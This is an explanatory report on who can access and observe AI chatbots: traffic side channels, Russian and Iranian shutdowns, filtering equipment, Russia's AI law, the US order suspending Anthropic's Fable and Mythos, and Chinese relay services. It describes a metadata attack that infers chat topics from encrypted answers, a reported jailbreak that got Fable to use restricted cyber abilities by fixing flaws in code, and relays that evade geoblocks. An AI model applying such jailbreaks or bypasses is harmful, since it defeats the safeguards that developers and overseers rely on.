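OpenAI's repair adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, which disguises its length. Microsoft copied this method, and Mistral did something similar. The repair may be better than the classifier's score of 92.9% against Microsoft's padding suggests. In the main test, the classifier had a similar score, 93.4%, against Microsoft's unpadded GPT-4o mini, and its projected precision was only 2.3% when it tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. A fall of a few points near the top of the scale can thus produce far more false alarms than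 real targets, which helps explain why McDonald and Bar Or judged the remaining risk impractical to exploit.

Other defences have drawbacks. Sending fake packets among the real ones doubles or triples the traffic. Grouping five tokens together removed most of the risk for most models, but the attack still scored 94.8% against GPT-4o mini, and grouping makes answers appear less smoothly. Users can also turn off streaming where the service allows it. On Microsoft's security blog, McDonald and Bar Or also recommend a VPN, which hides the destination from the local internet provider but lets the VPN company see the same traffic.

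iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the method against real users. This is only mildly reassuring, because an observer who records passing traffic leaves no trace on the user's phone or the company's servers.

### Foreign, domestic and local models compared

A user who wants privacy has to decide whom to keep out, because each arrangement leaves a different party able to read the conversation:

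| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Government best placed to demand it | What the internet provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model with logs abroad | The foreign company and any relay service | The foreign company's own | The service, times, volume and possibly the topic |
| Domestic model with logs at home | The domestic company | The user's own | Much the same |
| Model on the user's own machine | The user | The user's own, if it seizes the machine | The download, but none of the conversations |

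For most people who fear their own government, a foreign model is safer than a domestic one, provided they can reach it without being caught. The government may learn that they use it but has to get the text of their conversations from abroad. With a domestic model, officials can ask the company for the user's questions, so they don't need a classifier to guess the topic of an encrypted answer. A relay service weakens this advantage if its operator is in the user's country and keeps copies, because the police can get the text from the operator even when the model runs in California.

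Running a model locally keeps conversations from the AI company and the network operator, but it can leave chat histories on the disk, where anyone who takes the laptop could read them. Anyone who runs the model for other people may also store their questions. Users can't always tell whether an app advertised as local sends some requests elsewhere, although monitoring its network traffic would help.

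Conversations with an AI model need not be stored in the country where the model was made. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, so anyone can host it, and McDonald and Bar Or tested it on Microsoft's servers as well as DeepSeek's own. A German who used Microsoft's copy would leave the conversation with an American company instead of a Chinese one. That would meet the Berlin regulator's objection to storage in China but raise the usual questions about American access.

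## 2025–2026: shutdowns and allow-lists in Russia, Iran and other conflicts

When the network goes down, people can still use a model on their own machine but not a hosted one. In 2025 and 2026, Russia and Iran cut millions of people off from most of the internet and kept only approved services running. Russia did this on mobile networks, region by region, citing Ukrainian drones. Iran did it to almost the whole country, during protests and two wars.

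### Blocking by default

Global Voices' *Inside-net* (2025) describes Russia adopting an allow-list. This blocks every unlisted AI model at once, along with the VPNs and relay services that people used to reach it, whereas an ordinary filter needs a rule for each chatbot, mirror and relay service.

Allow-lists still let some unlisted traffic through. If network equipment recognizes listed sites by IP address, an unlisted service that shares an address with a listed shop stays reachable. Meduza (2026) reported that in August 2026, Russia's Digital Development Ministry asked hosting companies and content delivery networks to move listed sites to separate blocks of addresses. Sites can also change after approval, and one source described businesses that register as an online store and later offer a VPN.

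An allow-list restricts the subscriber's connection, but not necessarily the connection of the listed company's server. If an approved shop has built its assistant on a foreign model, customers could keep using the assistant as long as the shop's server can reach the model and the model's maker accepts the shop as a customer. This is an inference from how developer interfaces work, and nobody seems to have documented a case.

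### Russia's mobile shutdowns

Russia's official reason for switching off mobile networks is that drones with SIM cards can use them for navigation or control. The news site The Insider counted 200 mobile shutdowns in May and June 2025, according to *State control over the internet and digital platforms* by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that since February 2026 the Federal Security Service (FSB) has been able to order providers to cut internet and phone connections without a court order, on grounds that the president defines.

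Moscow lost most of its mobile internet from 6 to 24 March 2026. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) says the shutdown disrupted the metro, grocery stores and public toilets. It cites a source who told the Russian outlet The Bell that a map from the FSB's technical service marked where the internet had to be shut off. The Kremlin's spokesman gave no reason beyond "security". Some Ukrainian sources suggested that AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran had alarmed the Kremlin, but this is speculation.

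By summer, the emergency measure had become routine. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports an analysis by the monitoring company Vigo of about a billion mobile sessions. In July, only 30.5% of sessions were unrestricted in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, and about 49% in Moscow itself. In the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, the share was about 12% at the end of the month. Bryansk's share had fallen by 70.6 percentage points in six months, from more than 80%.

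These figures are shares of sessions, not people, and many of the people behind them also have a home connection. Russia has mostly left home connections outside the allow-list, though Global Voices mentions attempts to extend it to them. Someone in Moscow who reaches a foreign chatbot through a VPN may therefore lose access on the bus and regain it at home. In Belgorod, someone without a home connection could lack access nearly all the time.

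### How a service gets on the list

The ministry published its first list on 5 September 2025. The list included government services, marketplaces, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger MAX, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said his staff worked from a ranking of the most popular sites and would update the list weekly (Interfax, *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites*, 2025).

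Popularity is not the only criterion for getting on Russia's allow-lists. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no official procedure for applying. Aris reports that the lists differ by operator and region, and that a service generally has to keep its servers in Russia and block users who hide their IP address. According to www1.ru (2026), the listed medical apps, including ones for glucose sensors, process data only inside the country.

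The hosting rule alone would exclude ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose makers don't serve Russia. It would also exclude most relay services. A relay on a Russian server could meet the rule, but its operator would have to ask the government to approve a business that sells access to foreign models.

### Whether Yandex's and Sber's assistants stay reachable

None of the published versions examined here names an AI assistant. But the ministry's September list, reproduced on a Russian government site (druzhba09.gosuslugi.ru, 2025), includes "Yandex services" as a whole, and Carnegie Endowment also describes the entry as covering all of them. Yandex's assistant, Alice, is one of these services, so it should remain available when foreign models do not.

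The evidence that GigaChat, the assistant from the bank Sber, is on the white list is much weaker. The December 2025 update included Sber's mobile operator, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has updated the "white list" of sites* (2025), but this does not show that GigaChat was included. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026) mentions no AI assistant among the April 2026 additions, which included the supermarket chain Lenta and Solovyov's channel.

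A service on the allow-list may still fail to load. The Russian outlet CNews, cited by Aris, found that Sberbank would not load on any of the four largest mobile operators in late July 2026. During an outage in the Arkhangelsk region in October 2025, residents reported that banking apps, Google and card terminals had stopped working (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Only tests on phones during a restriction could show whether Alice and GigaChat work, and none appear to have been published.

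If Alice is the only assistant that loads, its users also have to consider who can read their questions. A Russian human rights lawyer told EUAA that police can access Russian companies' social networks and email services such as Yandex's, and that private emails have served as evidence in numerous criminal cases. Yandex also holds users' conversations with Alice, though the lawyer was not talking about chatbots.

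### VPNs and Telegram in 2026

Outside the restricted periods, Russians who want a foreign model usually need a VPN. By February 2026 Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPN services, and since December it had been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols, according to Human Rights Watch. Blocking a protocol, the pattern of messages that a type of VPN uses, also blocks new VPN services that rely on it.

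On 30 March the ministry told the country's large platforms that from 15 April they must turn away visitors who use a VPN or risk losing their place on the allow-list (bne IntelliNews' *Russia orders major websites to block VPN traffic from April 15* (2026)). A Russian who keeps a VPN on to use ChatGPT would have to switch it off to order groceries. Similar friction reduced posting on VK in Ukraine. Global Voices adds that companies must check for VPNs through their own apps, so a shopping app could reveal to the authorities which phones have one.

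These measures disrupted Russian services as well. Banking apps and state services stopped working during one attempt to block VPN traffic. The software executive Natalya Kasperskaya wrote that the regulator had taken down half of the Russian internet's services, then deleted the post and apologized.

Roskomnadzor began restricting Telegram on 10 February and later blocked it. Telegram matters for AI because it hosts bots, automated accounts that can pass messages to a model, as WeChat accounts did in China in 2022. The officially promoted replacement, MAX, had 77.5 million monthly users in February, compared with Telegram's 95.7 million, according to Human Rights Watch. Telegram had lost only 280,000 users since January. After the full block, its founder, Pavel Durov, said nearly 65 million Russians still used it every day. Durov benefits from a high figure, and nobody has counted how many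 of these users use AI bots.

### Iran's four stages

Several organizations measured Iran's shutdowns. Cloudflare counts requests from Iranian users to the sites it serves. IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, sends small test messages to Iranian IP addresses and counts the replies. The table combines their figures with a timeline from the Internet Society.

| Period | What happened | Measured effect |
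|---|---|---|
| 13–25 June 2025 | Disruption during the war with Israel, then a near-total shutdown from 18 June and a partial return from 21 June | Routes stayed largely announced, but almost nothing replied |
| 8–27 January 2026 | Shutdown during nationwide protests, with brief returns on 21 and 25 January | Traffic near zero, then about 25% of normal on 27 January |
| 28 February–26 May 2026 | Shutdown after American and Israeli air strikes | Traffic well under 1% of its earlier level |
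| From 26 May 2026 | Partial return, mostly in Tehran | At its first-day peak, 40% of the year's maximum |

Cloudflare (2026) found that Iran's IPv4 routes stayed in place through both shutdowns of 2026. Iran discarded most of the traffic instead of making operators withdraw the routes, and this allowed it to make exceptions. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes the same pattern in June 2025. A monitor that tracked only BGP announcements would have missed most of what happened.

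Iran's January 2026 shutdown was less selective than the one at the end of February, for which the authorities had prepared. In January they also cut the domestic network, mobile phones, landlines and even the SIM cards of privileged users, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) shows that almost no traffic entered the country in the first days of the January shutdown, while the later one had a small flow from the start that grew as more people and companies received permission.

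### Who kept foreign access

Officials, state media figures and other allies of the government had "white SIM cards", which bypass the filter. Mobile operators later sold a service called Internet Pro to approved businesses and professions, and the government formally introduced it on 14 April. DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026) reports that it came with a daily limit on foreign traffic. In January, merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to show business cards, register their devices' addresses and sign a promise not to misuse the connection, which worked only in certain parts of the building.

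*Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), by the digital rights group ASL19, covers 97 verified X accounts that the platform listed as based in Iran. Of these, 64 kept posting between 8 and 18 January, and 90 published a total of 40,591 posts from 28 February to 23 April. ASL19 found the accounts through a website that tracks people who stay online during shutdowns, so the sample shows what kinds of people had access but not how many. The account holders included journalists at state media, academics, members of parliament and some little-known supporters. A government spokesperson said in March that access went to people "who can better deliver the message".

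ASL19 also notes that official Iranian accounts were posting AI-generated material, which drew hundreds of millions of views in the first weeks of the war. Some people on the government's side could therefore use AI tools while most Iranians had no connection to the internet outside the country. It is unclear which tools they used or whether those tools ran in Iran.

### ChatGPT on a government's allow-list

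When Iran began restoring service in January, its list of permitted foreign sites included ChatGPT. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) also lists GitHub, Google, Gmail and Google Maps, and reports that Instagram, Telegram and YouTube still needed a VPN. The government seems to have chosen the permitted sites for economic reasons. The communications minister put the cost of the shutdown at about 5 trillion tomans a day, and officials thought online businesses could survive only about 20 days of it.

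The Iranian government had allowed ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't serve Iran. In October 2026, Gooya News carried a report from the Iranian agency Fars that the communications ministry had been bypassing OpenAI's restriction inside the network, which let people open the app without a VPN. The method had apparently just stopped working, and users were seeing a message that their country wasn't supported.

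A June report by the Iranian technology site Digiato (2026) may explain how it had worked. Iranian traffic was leaving through Azerbaijan and seemed to be counted as Azerbaijani, and Azerbaijan rose to third in a ranking of ChatGPT use. Modern.az's *Artificial intelligence ranking announced* reported that the country was 62nd in Microsoft's ranking of AI use for the first quarter. The two rankings measure different things, but Azerbaijanis alone are unlikely to have caused such a jump.

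Sending traffic through another country doesn't by itself change a user's IP address, as the rerouting of Kherson showed. Either the ministry or its carrier also replaced the addresses, or OpenAI was judging location by route. Neither report says which. If Fars is right, the Iranian government, which blocks much of the internet, spent months helping its citizens evade OpenAI's geoblock until the company put a stop to it.

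Filterwatch's (2026) list of the first foreign services to return in May included Wikipedia, Canva and Dropbox, but not ChatGPT. Internet access was still slow and uneven in June, and many VPNs had become useless or too expensive, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026). Vesti.az, citing the Iranian agency Tasnim, reported that access had returned by September to its level before the latest restrictions.

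### No sign of a domestic assistant

There is no good evidence that Iranians switched to a domestic AI assistant. *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps* (Heidarkhani, 2026) collects accounts from people who had spent more than two months on the domestic network. They described the messengers Rubika and Bale, the school platform Shad and the search engine Zarebin, but none of them mentioned a chatbot. Shad often failed to load pictures, a single image could take an hour to upload to Rubika, and a computer science student in Tehran found nothing worth learning on the network.

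An AI assistant hosted on a domestic server could have worked during the wartime shutdown, because local services stayed up. It would have failed in January, when the domestic network went down too. IODA found that Google Search was working again by late April, but only for material available on the domestic network.

Microsoft's quarterly figures on AI use don't show what people could use during the shutdowns, because they can count someone who used a chatbot in early February and never again. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) puts Iran among the countries where the number of AI users had grown fastest since June 2025, by more than 30%, even though Iran was almost entirely offline for about 51 of the quarter's 90 days. The same data, as Modern.az reports them, put AI use at 12.6% of working-age people in Iran, 9.5% in Russia and 9% in Ukraine.

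### Filtering equipment for sale

Foreign governments have been able to buy a filter like China's since 2018. In September 2025, a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents exposed the business of one seller, Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose co-founder Fang Binxing helped design the Great Firewall. Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship, lists Kazakhstan as Geedge's first foreign client, followed by Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Another client country is unidentified.

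Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, combines deep packet inspection with classifiers that recognize types of encrypted traffic. It can also contact a suspected VPN server to see how it responds, a technique called active probing. Customers can slow or block services, apply different rules to different regions, or cut a region off. In Pakistan, Geedge apparently reused machines left by the Canadian company Sandvine, so a country can change suppliers without rebuilding everything.

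In Myanmar, where the military has been fighting armed opponents since its 2021 coup, the equipment is in 26 data centres controlled by the junta's cyber security centre, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China’s Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025) names 13 telecom companies involved and reports that the system covers 33.4 million users. The system can locate subscribers in real time by linking their traffic to the mobile mast they are using. Justice For Myanmar, an activist group, warns that this helps the junta find and arrest opponents, though its announcement doesn't describe a particular arrest.

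The same functions would let the junta block a chatbot by name, or list the phones that contact it and their locations. The accounts of the leak reviewed here do not describe either use.

The Ethiopian government's conflict with forces in the Tigray region left about six million people without internet for roughly two years. The Star's *Six million silenced* (2022) quotes an athlete at the 2022 world championships who hadn't spoken to her parents in months. The article appeared before ChatGPT's release, so losing access to AI was not yet one of the outage's effects. Nothing in the published summaries connects Geedge to the outage.

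### What people lose in a war

Almost all the evidence on wartime shutdowns concerns the internet in general rather than AI models. In September 2025 the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet for two days while communities were recovering from an earthquake. Emergency communications failed, airlines grounded flights and banking stopped, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025). Aid workers lost their means of finding out who needed help, which was far more urgent than losing access to a chatbot.

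For journalists, the main loss is contact with sources. The fact-checking group Factnameh, whose findings ASL19 cites, found that most independent Iranian outlets on Telegram stopped publishing in January while a few state-linked networks continued. That left reporters abroad with mostly government supporters to quote from inside the country. A foreign chatbot that searches the web would have similarly skewed sources, because other people in Iran couldn't upload their testimony.

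A civilian might want a chatbot to explain a drug label, translate a message or work out how to treat a wound. People in countries at high risk of shutdowns may miss such help more than most. Vajjala finds in *Why AI Requires a Resilient Internet* that countries with the greatest risk of deliberate disruption also appear to be among the largest users of chatbots for news. This comparison between countries doesn't show what anyone did when the connection failed. No study appears to have asked civilians, reporters or aid workers how losing AI affected them.

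### What governments say they gain

Iran's government said its shutdowns denied information to its enemies and made cyberattacks harder. Madory cites the researcher Sara Bazoobandi, who argues that the shutdowns never meaningfully limited those enemies' military capabilities. The exemptions also weaken the government's case. A sociologist at the University of Tehran pointed out that officers and diplomats, the most likely targets of a cyberattack, kept full access. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said in September that filtering had undermined security during the recent wars because so many people used VPNs.

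Russia's argument is more plausible, since a drone that relies on the mobile network can lose its connection when the network goes down. But permitted sites and, in most cases, chatbots are no use to a drone pilot, so stopping drones doesn't require cutting off people whom the operator can identify. According to Aris, the head of the mobile company VimpelCom proposed this spring that operators keep full access for subscribers they can confidently recognize as human. That would let many Russians who have a VPN use foreign models again, but it would also tie access more closely to identity, as in Iran.

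### Satellites and local models

Satellite internet bypasses the domestic network. A Starlink terminal also doesn't use an Iranian provider's IP address, so an AI company may not detect that its user is in Iran. But terminals were scarce during the January shutdown, and the authorities jammed signals and searched homes for equipment, according to The National (2026). By early April they had arrested at least 46 people for selling Starlink connections.

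Others bought VPN access that still worked, at high prices. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes a user who switched on a VPN for a minute at a time to make 5 gigabytes last. Text chat would use little of that data. Even if each question and answer took a generous 50 kilobytes, including overhead, 5 gigabytes would cover 100,000 of them, although loading the chatbot's page uses far more. The difficulty is getting any connection and being accepted by the company that runs the chatbot.

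A model saved on a laptop before the shutdown has neither problem. It could translate a leaflet or explain how to clean water, but it would have no information about which roads are open or where a strike has just landed. Its medical advice is also harder to check without the web. It is unknown how many Iranians had saved a model in time.

On 30 September, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut the electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut the internet. Digital Impact Lab reads this as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, since a power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps. During a power cut, an AI model running locally on a laptop would work only until the battery ran out.

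## 2026: governments and companies tighten access to foreign models

An internet shutdown cuts off foreign AI models along with almost everything else abroad. In 2026 governments and companies also restricted particular models and users, mostly without interfering with the network, through laws, an order to a single American company and checks on individual accounts. The one failure that looks like a network block lasted a few hours, and no authority has explained it.

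### Russia proposes a ban on foreign AI and drops it

In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry published proposals that would let the state ban or restrict "cross-border" AI technologies. According to the technology lawyer Kirill Dyakov, cited by Osborn in Reuters, the phrase covered every foreign model that sends users' questions and conversations to a developer outside Russia, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A Russian company could still run China's Qwen or DeepSeek on its own servers, because the data would stay there.

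The state news agency RIA added that any model with more than 500,000 users a day would have to store Russian users' information in Russia for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't serve Russia, so they were unlikely to build storage there. If one of their models passed the threshold anyway, the rule would have given the authorities a legal reason to block it. The ministry said it wanted to protect citizens from "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms". Osborn points out that the rules would probably also have brought customers to Sberbank and Yandex.

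By 22 June the government had given up the ban. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, which draws on Russian press reports, the bill had shrunk from 21 articles to 13 and now covered only large foundation models. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said businesses could keep choosing the technology that suited them. According to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026), the government also would not require all of the country's information systems to use Russian models.

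Russian companies had complained that the first version of the bill would raise their costs, delay products and push development abroad. The bill was meant to favour "sovereign" and "national" models, which had to be developed in Russia, by Russian citizens, on Russian data. Companies pointed out that no Russian model met all these criteria, since all of them used foreign components and open datasets.

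Experts also told the newspaper Izvestia that a ban would have shut down working Russian products built on open foreign models such as DeepSeek. I find this explanation less convincing. On Dyakov's reading, a DeepSeek model running on Russian servers was never cross-border, so a ban would have stopped only products that send requests to DeepSeek's own service. But businesses had no guarantee that regulators would share his reading.

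A presidential council on civil law objected to the first draft for other reasons. It found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These objections explain why the sections on liability and authorship were dropped, but they probably don't explain the removal of the ban.

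### What the July law favours

The State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed the law on 8 July. It covers models with at least 1 billion parameters and creates two privileged categories. A sovereign model needs a Russian developer who can reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model also needs a Russian developer, but it may contain foreign components, even another developer's model, if they have an open-source licence. A source told the business outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

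Models of both kinds must process requests and keep data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. They must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and traditional moral values. In return, their developers get state support, easier access to datasets and permission to train on copyrighted works that are lawfully obtained or openly available. Denuo assumes they won't have to pay for this permission.

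The government kept some of the power it had asked for in March. It can specify when organizations may use only sovereign or national models, so it could still exclude foreign ones from public services and regulated industries. Existing systems have until 1 September 2032 to adapt. CNews reports that foreign systems in sensitive fields must also keep all data in Russia.

Much of the law's effect depends on rules that the government had not yet written when the law passed. State Duma chairman Vyacheslav Volodin called the law a framework in the Duma's announcement and said that the Duma must return to its main provisions before the end of the year. The law took effect on 1 September, except for some provisions that take effect in March 2027.

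### The American order of 12 June

While Russia was redrafting its bill, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, Fable to the public and Mythos mostly to vetted organizations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Until then, American export controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

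The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Citizenship therefore mattered more than location, and the usual checks on an AI account don't reveal citizenship. A Canadian living in Seattle has an American IP address, phone number and bank card. An American on holiday in Berlin appears foreign, although the order allowed that person to use both models.

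To identify foreign users, Anthropic would have had to check every user's identity documents. Even a very good check would have missed some. If it missed one in a thousand, 100 million foreign users would have produced 100,000 violations.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, which left the company hours, at most, to decide. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, explains that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Customers could still use older, less powerful Claude models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

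### Why the government acted, and what Anthropic objected to

In its letter, the Commerce Department cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Fable is built on Mythos, and that Fable's safeguards are supposed to keep the public from using Mythos's cybersecurity abilities.

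According to Anthropic, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities. Before launch, government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities.

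Anthropic argued more broadly that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how the company had behaved as well as how serious the flaw was. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had lost its trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Both accounts come from interested parties, and outsiders have little to check them against.

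The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers therefore saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company for advertising its products as if they were munitions.

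### How Fable and Mythos came back

In late June the US government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos or Fable. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was due to be available worldwide again on 1 July.

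According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Reuters also mentions new safeguards. None of this settles the argument about motives, because the government could have asked for such promises whether it was worried about a flaw or wanted a more obedient company.

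Mythos returned more slowly. On 8 July, more than a week after the licence requirement ended, Reuters reported that only some "trusted" American organizations could use it.

The order may have a lasting effect on how companies identify their users. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. A company that already knew its users' citizenship could obey a similar order without cutting off citizens of its own country. European governments, whose citizens had suddenly lost access to both models, responded through diplomacy.

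### Beijing considers limits on its own models

On the day the Duma passed its law, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai attended. The report relies on three unnamed people. Two said the talks covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed prosecuting leaks or theft of AI technology under the national security law.

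Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. That worry gives China a reason to build a similar model but doesn't by itself explain why it would restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Reuters describes the talks as part of a wider effort to keep Chinese AI in the country. In April, for example, the state planner had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders.

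In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a system for open-source AI that may indicate what officials are considering. Developers of basic tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be restricted to domestic use. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal, but this doesn't make it policy. In July it was unclear whether any limits would follow.

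For a hosted model, such a limit would work like a company's geoblock, except that the company's own government would impose it. For an open-weight model, officials would have to act before publication because they can't recall published copies. That may be why two of Reuters' sources thought the restrictions might cover only future models.

### China warns against relay services

Chinese officials had meanwhile turned their attention to the relay services that people in China use to reach American models. In June the Ministry of State Security warned developers about grey-market relays, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). The warning raised concerns about privacy breaches and illegal data trading. The authorities reportedly acted against the services themselves in August, but this is less well documented than the June warning.

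A relay operator pools accounts at a company such as Anthropic and gives customers its own access keys, so Anthropic sees only the relay's address and account.

The ministry's concern about privacy is reasonable, because the most common relay program, sub2api, includes a feature for auditing prompts, which presumably lets the operator read what customers send. Two of sub2api's 26 commercial sponsors sell accounts for AI services. The security company Team Cymru says such sellers exploit promotional offers and may use stolen credentials.

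Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, describes Team Cymru's search for relay servers. Researchers first confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000. These figures are for servers, not users, and some of the increase may come from longer searching. Even so, the scale suggests that official pressure was far from eliminating relays by September.

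The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If the largest company had removed every relay it hosted, more than 9,600 would have remained.

Team Cymru also studied 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to them. Each address uploaded an average of up to 440 megabytes a day, far more than a person could type. Software agents that repeatedly send long files of code could upload that much, as could many people sharing one address.

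### What the traffic shows about distillation

American complaints about relays focus on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than developing them independently would cost. In September 2026, three US security agencies, including the FBI, warned in a joint advisory that Chinese AI firms were distilling American models on a large scale.

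Team Cymru's data don't show whether the relays were being used to distill models. Seventeen of them sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's developer interface and received about 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic says this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the prompts or the answers. Someone distilling a model wants its answers, so traffic made up almost entirely of uploads seems to fit coding work at least as well, since a programmer's tool may send thousands of lines and get back a one-line correction.

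Anthropic could protect itself from distillation by keeping out Chinese AI developers, but it mostly just loses customers when it keeps out ordinary Chinese programmers. Relays make the two groups hard to tell apart, which gives the company a reason to block both.

### ChatGPT fails in Russia for a few hours

On 6 September, Russians began reporting that ChatGPT's site and app had stopped working. Complaints came from 27 regions, including Moscow, St Petersburg and Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). Business FM's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported on 7 September that access had returned after some hours.

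The technology site Comss tested chatgpt.com from five connection points in Russia. All five connections broke during the TLS handshake, when the site's name is usually readable. Other OpenAI addresses, such as openai.com, still worked.

This pattern fits blocking by SNI. A fault at a single local provider is unlikely because so many regions were affected, and OpenAI was probably not refusing the connections itself, since its refusals normally arrive as readable messages. Sending the name chatgpt.com to an unrelated server would have been a further check.

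Even if a block were confirmed, it would be unclear whether anyone had meant to block ChatGPT. Roskomnadzor may have been testing a rule, or it may have made a mistake, as it did when it throttled Twitter in 2021. The cause could also be a fault in the networks that carry OpenAI's traffic to Russia.

The failure came five days after the AI law took effect, but the government had removed the law's provision for banning foreign models. Roskomnadzor doesn't need that provision, since it has used its TSPU inspection boxes against sites that were not on the official blocking register. Removing it therefore gives ChatGPT's Russian users little protection.

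### Anthropic's tests of location and ownership

Anthropic restricts who may use Claude by location. Since September 2025, it has also barred firms that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as Russia and China.

A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Moscow bank is therefore not allowed to use Claude, even if all its staff live in Singapore. A Russian citizen who works for a German firm in Berlin passes both tests. Russia's AI law uses a similar ownership threshold, counting a company as Russian if Russian citizens or public bodies control more than 50% of the votes. A joint venture with a 40% foreign partner could therefore qualify to build a sovereign model but be barred from using Claude.

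Anthropic introduced the ownership test because firms from excluded countries were reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the test would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic gave distillation as one reason for accepting that loss. It said companies controlled by those countries could use its models to improve their own and then compete with American and allied firms.

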